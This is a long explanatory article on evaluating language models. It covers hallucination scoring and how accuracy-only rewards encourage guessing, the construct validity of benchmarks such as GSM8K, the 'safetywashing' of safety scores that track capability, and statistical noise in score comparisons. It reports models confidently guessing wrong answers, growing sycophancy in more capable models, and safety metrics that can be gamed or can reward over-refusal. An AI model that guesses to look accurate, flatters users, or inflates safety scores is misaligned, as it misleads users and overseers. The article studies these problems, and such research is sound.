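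Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models. By default, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini had higher accuracy, with 20.6% right, but it got 76.8% wrong, more than three times as many errors. When both models were prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, with 21.8% right compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

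This makes the comparison of what the models know fairer, but it also hides the difference that matters most to users. When told to guess, both models got more than 76% of questions wrong. People seldom state a penalty when they ask a chatbot something, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so they get its default behaviour. A model could do very well on open rubrics and still guess in every ordinary conversation. Developers would also need to test without stating the rule, and choose a penalty that suits their product.

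### How much models differ

Artificial Analysis designed its benchmark AA-Omniscience to penalise guessing. The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models must answer without looking anything up. The net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer.

The company also reports what it calls the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as

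wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, and the two Google models ran at high effort. Artificial Analysis also lists Carbon at 4% at medium effort, so the rate may depend on the setting as well as the model.

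Hallucination rates are easy to misread. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score, answers 79% of the questions correctly and scores 67, so it must answer about 12% wrongly. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, and that share is its hallucination rate. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, so choosing models by this number alone would reward excessive caution, just as accuracy rewards guessing. OpenAI similarly notes that a small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while one with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

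The net score avoids both extremes. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that in early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 58%. Gemini therefore gave about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Claude about 33. Gemini's 11-point lead in accuracy shrank to a 3-point lead in net score, 13 to 10.

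These figures do not show why the models differ, because Artificial Analysis tested finished models and did not examine how their developers had trained them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on many of the same accuracy-graded tests, yet the rates for their models range from 4% to 59%. If anything, this spread suggests that public benchmarks alone do not determine a model's behaviour.

### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

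OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". This must be literally true, because running a test doesn't change a model's parameters. A benchmark's scoring rule can affect a model only through how developers use the benchmark.

A scoring rule changes a model's behaviour most directly when a developer uses it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose that on a hard question the model sometimes guesses, with a 25% chance of being right, and sometimes abstains. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guesses average 0.25 and abstentions 0, so training makes guessing more likely. If wrong answers score −1 instead, guesses average −0.5 and training makes guessing less likely. But the developer chooses this reward, and it needn't match the scoring rule of any public benchmark. Many developers also use rewards learned from human ratings, which may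 favour confident answers for other reasons.

The scoring rule can also change behaviour through selection, because developers who compare data mixtures, settings and checkpoints by accuracy will tend to keep the versions that guess. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development. The Olmo team's account of its own work supports this in general, but it doesn't describe a case in which a more cautious model lost out. The *Nature* experiment doesn't provide such a case either, since it shows what a developer who went by accuracy would choose but involved no training and no developers' decisions. GPT-5-mini is a small counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it scored below an older model on SimpleQA accuracy.

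*AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, also states that rewarding guesses reinforces overconfidence in the later stages of training. It gives this as a reason for building the benchmark, but the passage cites no experiment to support it.

After pretraining, the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned internally to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were correct. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts, which show a worse match after reinforcement learning. This fits their account, but the training changed many things at once, so the charts can't isolate the effect of giving no credit for "I don't know". A cleaner test would train two copies of a model with rewards that differed only on that point.

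Some hallucinations have causes that a new scoring rule wouldn't remove. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, got the answer right by spelling the word out. A penalty for wrong answers would at most have taught DeepSeek-V3 to decline the question.

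*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for an explanation inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the larger margin about 81% of the time on average. The models therefore had usable information about which questions they couldn't answer, but they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

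Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Some, in earlier layers, build up a preference for answering, and later ones counteract it, but often too weakly. The researchers call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. Their finding explains how a model comes to answer but not why training left it that way, so it is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' account. It also suggests another remedy, which doesn't require changing any benchmark. A small program that read those components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did.

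Accuracy grading very likely contributes to guessing, because it clearly rewards this and developers choose models by score. How much it contributes is still unknown.

Recent models hallucinate less, possibly because developers are responding to tests that penalise guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Both improvements came after AA-Omniscience appeared, but the models also changed in many other ways. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after its own researchers had published their argument, so understanding the incentive evidently wasn't enough to fix the problem.

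At least one developer has changed how it reports scores. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score, which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Reporting the score doesn't show whether Anthropic also uses it in training or to choose between versions.

Artificial Analysis has gone further and built abstention into a headline ranking. The Decoder reported that in January 2026 the company dropped three older tests from its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number, and added AA-Omniscience. Under the current weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% of the index and 1 minus the hallucination rate for 5%. For a model that knows 60% of the answers and abstains on the rest, a first guess is worthwhile under these weights only if it has more than about a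 56% chance of being right. For a model that knows 80%, the threshold is about 71%, because each error is a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right. But another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert questions on which a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so a wild guess there can still raise a model's ranking.

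## How can one tell whether a test measures what it claims to measure?

Many benchmarks are named after qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning, language understanding or safety. A benchmark score is evidence about such a quality only if success on the tasks depends on that quality. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly either.

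### The idea of construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the idea that AI researchers now use. They call such a quality a construct, meaning an attribute that researchers suppose people have and that affects how they do on a test. In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

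A psychologist who only wants to use a test to predict sweating just needs to show that the scores correlate with sweating. But if she says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, she has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Anxious students should also seem tense to their friends, while ambitious students should have different career plans from less ambitious ones. If the scores correlate with tenseness and not with career plans, the anxiety explanation becomes more convincing.

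Construct validity is a matter of degree. Cronbach and Meehl estimate rough bounds on it by treating the square of a correlation as the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which has nothing to do with creativity as the researcher defines it. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, at least about 36% is relevant. The relevant share is therefore between about 36% and 84%.

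### Five checks, applied to GSM8K

Psychologists have names for several kinds of evidence about a test:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a test of the quality | Have people who know the subject read the tasks |
| Content | The tasks represent everything that the quality covers | Define the full range of tasks and compare the sample with it |
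| Predictive | Scores forecast later performance | Record scores, measure the later performance separately and correlate the two |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same quality | Correlate them with those measures |
| Discriminant | Scores agree less with measures of other qualities | Correlate them with tests of something else |

GSM8K is a useful benchmark for trying these checks because researchers often read its scores as evidence of mathematical reasoning. It consists of school word problems. A typical one might ask how much a baker earns if she sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at $3 each. A program marks the model correct if its final answer matches the answer key, which is 54 in this case.

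Face validity is weak evidence that a test measures what it claims to measure. GSM8K has good face validity, since teachers use similar problems to test children's reasoning. But Cronbach and Meehl point out that a column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of heat, yet the thermometer proved better than the sense of touch, which people first used to judge it.

The content validity of the GSM8K benchmark depends on the claim it is used to support. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, consider it generally valid for school mathematics. GSM8K's creators gave the problem writers varied prompts and had people check the dataset before its release. But basic arithmetic is a small part of mathematics, and the problems also test reading. If pupils often misread the questions in a mathematics test, a low score no longer means that they are bad at mathematics. GSM8K's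 creators acknowledge that reading comprehension adds to the difficulty, but they did no error analysis that might separate reading errors from reasoning errors.

One could check predictive validity by recording many models' GSM8K scores and later counting how often each model makes mistakes on real documents such as invoices. Bean and colleagues mention no such study in their critique. They cite a less demanding check, in which models did considerably worse on new questions similar to GSM8K's. Contamination probably explains the drop. They also recommend rewording the questions, since small changes in wording can alter a model's answers.

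Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models, which provide some data on convergent and discriminant validity. GSM8K correlated at 0.96 with BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult tasks. But BIG-Bench Hard includes detecting sarcasm and recommending films, and it correlated just as closely with the knowledge test MMLU. The average correlation among eight benchmarks was 0.82.

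Krakauer also removed what five benchmarks had in common, using the 19 models with complete scores. After this, the mathematics test GSM8K was closer to the programming test HumanEval than to MATH, a harder mathematics test. This pattern accounts for less than 7% of the variation in scores and may simply reflect difficulty, because GSM8K and HumanEval are both fairly easy.

An experiment can show more about what a test measures than correlations between finished models can. When the Olmo team trained a model on problems in the style of MATH, its GSM8K score rose about as much as its MATH score, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. This is the expected pattern if the two mathematics tests measure something mathematical. Cronbach and Meehl recommend experiments of this kind, but they warn that if coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork,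 that counts against the test. The Olmo model's gains could likewise partly reflect a knack for written test problems.

The evidence supports reading a high GSM8K score as a sign of skill at school word problems, at least for a model that hasn't seen the questions. It gives much less support for claims about mathematical reasoning in general.

### How often researchers check

Bean and colleagues reviewed how well benchmark papers justify their tests. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" in titles and abstracts left 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

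| What the reviewers found | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave a contested definition, among those with one | 47.8% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of its kind | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

A definition is contested if other researchers might reasonably reject it, as is often the case with "harmlessness". The review also found that 12.3% of papers took all their tasks from whatever data was readily available. Doing so can damage content validity in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME mathematics competition forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark made from these questions would not predict how models handle larger numbers, on which they do worse.

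The percentages depend on the reviewers' judgment. Two reviewers coded each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, this means agreeing about 76% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, although 16.0% is low even allowing for the disagreement.

The review also doesn't establish that about half of the benchmarks are valid, because the reviewers accepted fairly light evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. A benchmark can also be valid even if its creators never showed it. The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some influential ones.

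Psychology is an imperfect model for AI researchers. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists test construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Can a benchmark measure general ability?

A test's validity is hardest to establish when the test claims to measure something broad. In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure general ability, even within one field such as vision or language. The title refers to a Sesame Street book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, but whose rooms hold an odd assortment of things and whose door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

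Raji and colleagues illustrate the argument with ImageNet and the language benchmark GLUE. They object that convenience, rather than a theory of the ability being tested, guided the choice of tasks. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and dropped those with licensing problems, complex formats or too little room for improvement. Raji and colleagues add that any dataset covers only part of the world. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and 1% from China. They also argue that no dataset is neutral. For instance, searching in Hindi instead of English for pictures of weddings or spices would have produced a very different ImageNet.

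These observations seem right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them directly. A finite sample can represent something much larger. An opinion poll does this because the pollster can say who belongs to the population and choose people from it at random. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up language understanding, so nobody can sample them this way. This lack of a defined population is a more serious problem for general benchmarks than their limited size.

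The arbitrary choice of tasks matters less if skills at very different tasks are correlated, because almost any varied selection would then give similar results. Krakauer cites research in which separately constructed batteries of human intelligence tests gave general scores that correlated above 0.95. Language models' scores on different tasks are also correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

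However, such samples contain both weak and strong models, which almost any test can tell apart. When models perform similarly, the choice of tasks can still decide which one ranks first, as Dehghani and colleagues found with SuperGLUE. Agreement between existing benchmarks also gives no evidence of how models perform on tasks that none of them include.

Raji and colleagues would reserve benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, including audits, error analysis and systematic test suites.

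### Looking for abilities behind the scores

The single factor comes from a factor model, a statistical method that psychologists use to look for abilities behind test scores. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error:

score = loading₁ × ability₁ + loading₂ × ability₂ + … + error

A loading measures how strongly a benchmark depends on an ability. Nobody observes the abilities, so a program searches for loadings that reproduce the correlations between scores. If all scores and abilities are standardized, two benchmarks that have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on one ability and share nothing else should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

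Suppose two mathematics tests correlate at 0.72 with each other but at only 0.2 with a history quiz. This would suggest a separate mathematical ability. If all three tests instead correlated at about 0.7, one general factor would be enough to explain the scores, and they would provide no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

A general factor needn't be an ability. Vocabulary, running speed and shoe size all rise with age in children aged 5 to 15, so a factor analysis of the three would find a strong common factor that was mostly age. Model size can likewise produce a common factor in test scores, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything.

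Kearns (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2025) studied this effect with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the scores predicted from model size. A standard factor model produced one factor accounting for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and size alone explained about 47% of the variation in that factor.

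Kearns therefore changed the model in two ways. He let size influence the abilities, which in turn determine the scores. He also allowed for the fact that scores can't exceed 100% and seldom fall far below the rate for blind guessing. If B is a model's score and c is the score from guessing, he replaced B with a rescaled version of

log((B − c) / (1 − B))

On a yes-or-no task, this makes an improvement from 90% to 95% count twice as much as one from 70% to 75%.

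With both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, so none dominated. But rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). The dominant factor in the standard model therefore seems to result more from the scale of the scores than from leaving out size. All three new factors still correlated with size.

The new model had mixed results on other tests. Including size improved the fit on measures that penalise complexity but made it slightly worse on others. Kearns also used the estimated abilities to predict scores on tasks he had left out. His average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but chance could easily produce that difference.

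Companies often keep the size of their strongest models secret, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. Across 96 configurations of recent models with scores on twelve benchmarks, the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. Adjusting for release date lowered this by 14.9 percentage points, but because newer models are better, the adjustment also removes some real progress. A strong general factor remained. Researchers disagree about how many narrower abilities accompany it, partly because they use different rules for which factors to keep. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), for example, splits broad abilities such as reasoning into several more specific ones.

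### Safety scores that follow capability

If many benchmarks measure much the same thing, one with a new name may not measure anything new. In July 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this for AI safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They combined twelve capability benchmarks, including GSM8K, into one score per model and correlated it with results on safety benchmarks, using 26 chat models for most of the analysis.

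| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Matching human preferences | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

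The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the top three safety benchmarks were at least as closely tied to general capability as typical capability benchmarks are to each other. This is a failure of discriminant validity. A company could train a larger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

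A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect, whatever the reason, so a score that correlates highly with general capability is still meaningful. But one can't tell from the score alone whether safety research achieved anything beyond general improvement. A correlation near zero doesn't prove that a test is good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too. The correlation of −0.67 is far from zero and means that more capable models in this sample were more sycophantic, so making a model more capable would not by itself have improved its score.

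Whether a test measures what it claims to measure can also depend on the metric. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Across models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also rewards right answers. The other measure, which isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20.

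The models in *Safetywashing*, such as Llama 3 70B, are now far behind the best, so the individual correlations may no longer hold. More recent work studies agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records found with the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated with it at only 0.16.

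A more basic flaw of F1 here is that it rewards labeling every record unsafe. A program that does this finds all the unsafe records, and because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, 52.7% of its labels are correct. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, even though they could partly tell safe and unsafe records apart.

The safety benchmarks also ranked models differently. Out of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it was the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge. Both results could be correct, because the benchmarks test different behaviour. AgentHarm's score also doesn't distinguish refusing a harmful task from attempting it and failing, so a weak model can look safe.

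Wang and colleagues also found some convergent evidence. After they adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests. This supports using AgentHarm to measure that behaviour, but not safety as a whole.

### Is it enough for a test to predict?

Cronbach and Meehl accept that, for some purposes, it doesn't matter what a test measures as long as it predicts useful performance. An employer may not care whether workers can arrange blocks, but can still use a block test if it predicts how well they do the job. In the same way, a company could use GSM8K scores without any theory of mathematical reasoning if they predicted how well models handle its invoices.

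The difficulty is measuring the useful performance. In 2021, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers for *Are We Learning Yet?* They noted that researchers had only recently begun to study in depth whether progress on a benchmark carries over to related problems, and that many popular benchmarks don't represent any real application.

Zhu's study includes four benchmarks of economically useful work, such as GDPval, which covers paid professional tasks. These did not form a factor of their own, so the factor analysis gave no sign that they measure a separate ability. Yet three factors from the other benchmarks predicted scores on them slightly better than one general factor did, lowering the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The single factor did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. A developer who only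 wants to forecast these scores might therefore do better with several numbers than with one. But GDPval is itself a benchmark, and predicting a model's score on it is not the same as predicting how well the model will do someone's job.

Prediction without understanding also works poorly in new situations. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a counsellor who must forecast a client's behaviour in circumstances where nobody has measured the test's accuracy, so she has to rely on what psychologists know about anxiety in general. Developers of general-purpose models are often in her position, because people use the models for tasks that nobody tested.

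Goodhart's law is a further reason to know what a test measures. If training on thousands of GSM8K-style problems raised a model's score, a company might expect the model to handle invoices better because GSM8K scores had previously correlated with performance on invoices. The company would have reason to check this if it knew how much the score depended on familiarity with such problems.

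## When is the difference between two scores larger than chance?

Even a valid test has some noise, so a developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to know how large chance differences between their scores usually are. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers report uncertainty, so readers often have to estimate it themselves.

### The error in one score

The standard error is roughly how far a score typically lies from the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For a model that passes a share p of n questions, it is

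√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model passes 80% of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the score is 80% give or take 3.5 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks.

The standard error formula treats the questions as independent random draws from a much larger, unseen pool, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Nobody draws benchmark questions this way, so the standard error doesn't account for bias in how their creators chose them.

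Many benchmarks also contain groups of related questions. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller corrects for this with an extra term that grows as results within a group become more correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, each passage would count as a single question. For Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which makes the 9,622 questions about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

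### Comparing two models task by task

Suppose model A passes 80% of 500 tasks and model B passes 82% of the same tasks. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points, so B's 2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

But the models faced the same tasks, and most tasks don't help to separate them. Say that both models pass 390 tasks and both fail 80. They disagree on the other 30, of which B passes 20 and A passes 10. If d is the share of tasks on which they disagree and g is the gap, the standard error of the gap is

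√((d − g²) / n) = √((0.06 − 0.02²) / 500)

This is about 1.1 points, less than half the earlier figure. The gap is still inconclusive because the 95% interval, about −0.1 to 4.1 points, includes zero. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 10 about one time in ten.

Real models usually disagree more than this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most evaluations, the standard error of the gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, that would be 1.8 points, which corresponds to disagreement on about 80 tasks instead of 30. Two models near 80% would then have to be about 3.5 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation.

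An inconclusive lead is still some evidence. With a standard error of 1.8 points and no other reason to prefer either model, a 2-point lead makes it about 87% likely that B is really better. If both models cost the same, a developer who has to pick one should pick B, but would need stronger evidence to announce it as an advance.

Counting wins across several benchmarks can also mislead. In Miller's made-up example, the model Galleon leads Dreadnought by 2.5 points on MATH, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on the programming test HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM. Dreadnought wins two of the three, but chance could easily explain both of its leads, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and MGSM's problems come in related groups. Galleon's lead on MATH, which has 5,000 problems, is the only reliable one.

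### Running the same test again

A language model picks each token partly at random, so it may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The variance of a score (the square of its standard error) therefore has two parts:

(variation between questions + average variation between answers to the same question) / n

Averaging K answers to each question divides the variance from randomness in the model's answers by K, but doesn't change the variance from the choice of questions. Miller gives an example where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, so with one answer per question, randomness in the answers contributes twice as much variance as the choice of questions. In this example, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

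Developers sometimes try to remove this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. Miller advises against it. At temperature zero, a model with a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly always gets it right, and one with a 40% chance always gets it wrong. This moves the variation from the answers to the questions, where averaging repeated answers can't reduce it. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the variation was between questions at a low temperature and between answers at a high one, but the total stayed about the same.

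When Wang compared pairs of models, most of the noise usually came from variation between a model's answers to the same problem, so collecting repeated answers helped a great deal. For a model that passes half of HumanEval, a gap would have to be about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance if we treat the two scores as independent, and about 8 points if we compare them problem by problem. If we also collected many answers per problem, a gap of 2 to 4 points would be enough.

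Agents' scores vary a lot between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, from three models in two software setups. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Variation on a single task can be much larger. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, repeated runs of one task earned 0 and 19 points out of 28. Small differences early in a run can lead an agent to take completely different steps later.

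Rerunning a model on a fixed set of tasks shows only how much its answers vary from run to run. The Olmo team's GPQA scores varied by 1.5 points between such runs, but this figure understates how much the scores might change with other questions.

Rerunning a test also doesn't reveal the effect of conditions that stay the same in every run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents working at a computer's command line, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Two companies that test their models on different machines could therefore get a repeatable gap in scores that the models didn't cause.

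Miller also calculates that a benchmark needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. This assumes that the developer has already removed the variation between a model's answers to the same question. With one answer per question, Wang's rule of thumb implies about 1,400 questions for models scoring near 80% and 2,200 for models scoring near 50%. Many agent benchmarks have a few hundred tasks or fewer, so a single run can't reliably detect a gap this small.

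### Choosing data with small models

Laboratories can't afford to train a full-sized model on every candidate dataset, so, like the Olmo team, they use small models to predict which dataset will be best. *DataDecide* tested such predictions by training 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data. The paper counted one dataset as better than another if its average score across the three seeds was higher at the largest size.

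The small models succeeded in about 80% of comparisons across ten benchmarks taken together, but results varied greatly between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for the largest models gave useful rankings. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, the rankings were barely better than chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the largest models.

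A benchmark can reliably rank two training datasets only if their scores differ by more than the combined noise of their training runs. When only the random seed changed, the accuracy of some one-billion-parameter models varied with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. If the true difference between two datasets is one point, comparing a single run of each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

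Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, expressed this idea as a signal-to-noise ratio that developers can calculate for any benchmark. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the group's average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by that model's average. If models range from 40% to 50% around an average of 45%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the ratio is (10/45) / (0.5/45), or 20. Measuring noise this way requires no extra training, and in a separate experiment the variation between checkpoints closely tracked the variation between seeds.

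Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often results from small models identified the better dataset. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well, which makes sense because a wide spread of scores doesn't help if each score is unreliable.

Heineman and colleagues then tried to improve the ratio. Averaging each model's score over several checkpoints raised the share of correct choices from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of all 30 benchmarks. Keeping only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the best ratios raised the share by 2.6 points on that benchmark. So a smaller test can be better for choosing data, but it covers less of what MMLU is meant to measure. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may point to faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak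 evidence, because chance alone would produce an overlap of about 7.

The largest gains came from replacing the usual pass-or-fail metric with bits per byte, the probability-based metric that the Olmo team used to choose its data mixture:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual metric | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct choices, usual metric | Correct choices, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
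| MBPP (code) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (code) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |

Heineman and colleagues' definition uses the same metric to score the small and the large models. The 95.3% for MBPP therefore measures how well small models predict which large model will give more probability to the correct program, not which will write more working programs. *DataDecide* includes a more demanding comparison, which uses a probability-based metric for the small models but ordinary accuracy for the large ones. About 80% of choices were still right on the two code benchmarks, but choices stayed close to chance on two mathematics benchmarks.

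Some wrong choices come from the training setup, not noise. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that a minor change in the learning rate could change which dataset produced the better small model. A developer who always used the same learning rate might make the same wrong choice every time.

### How a metric can create or hide a jump

Small models do so badly on code and mathematics partly because these benchmarks give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a task has 10 steps, a model gets each one right with probability q, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The chance of passing is q¹⁰:

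| Chance of getting a step right | Average number of steps right, of 10 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, but its score barely rises at first and then rises sharply. On a test of 500 tasks, the model in the first row would most likely score zero, so a developer might conclude that it had no ability.

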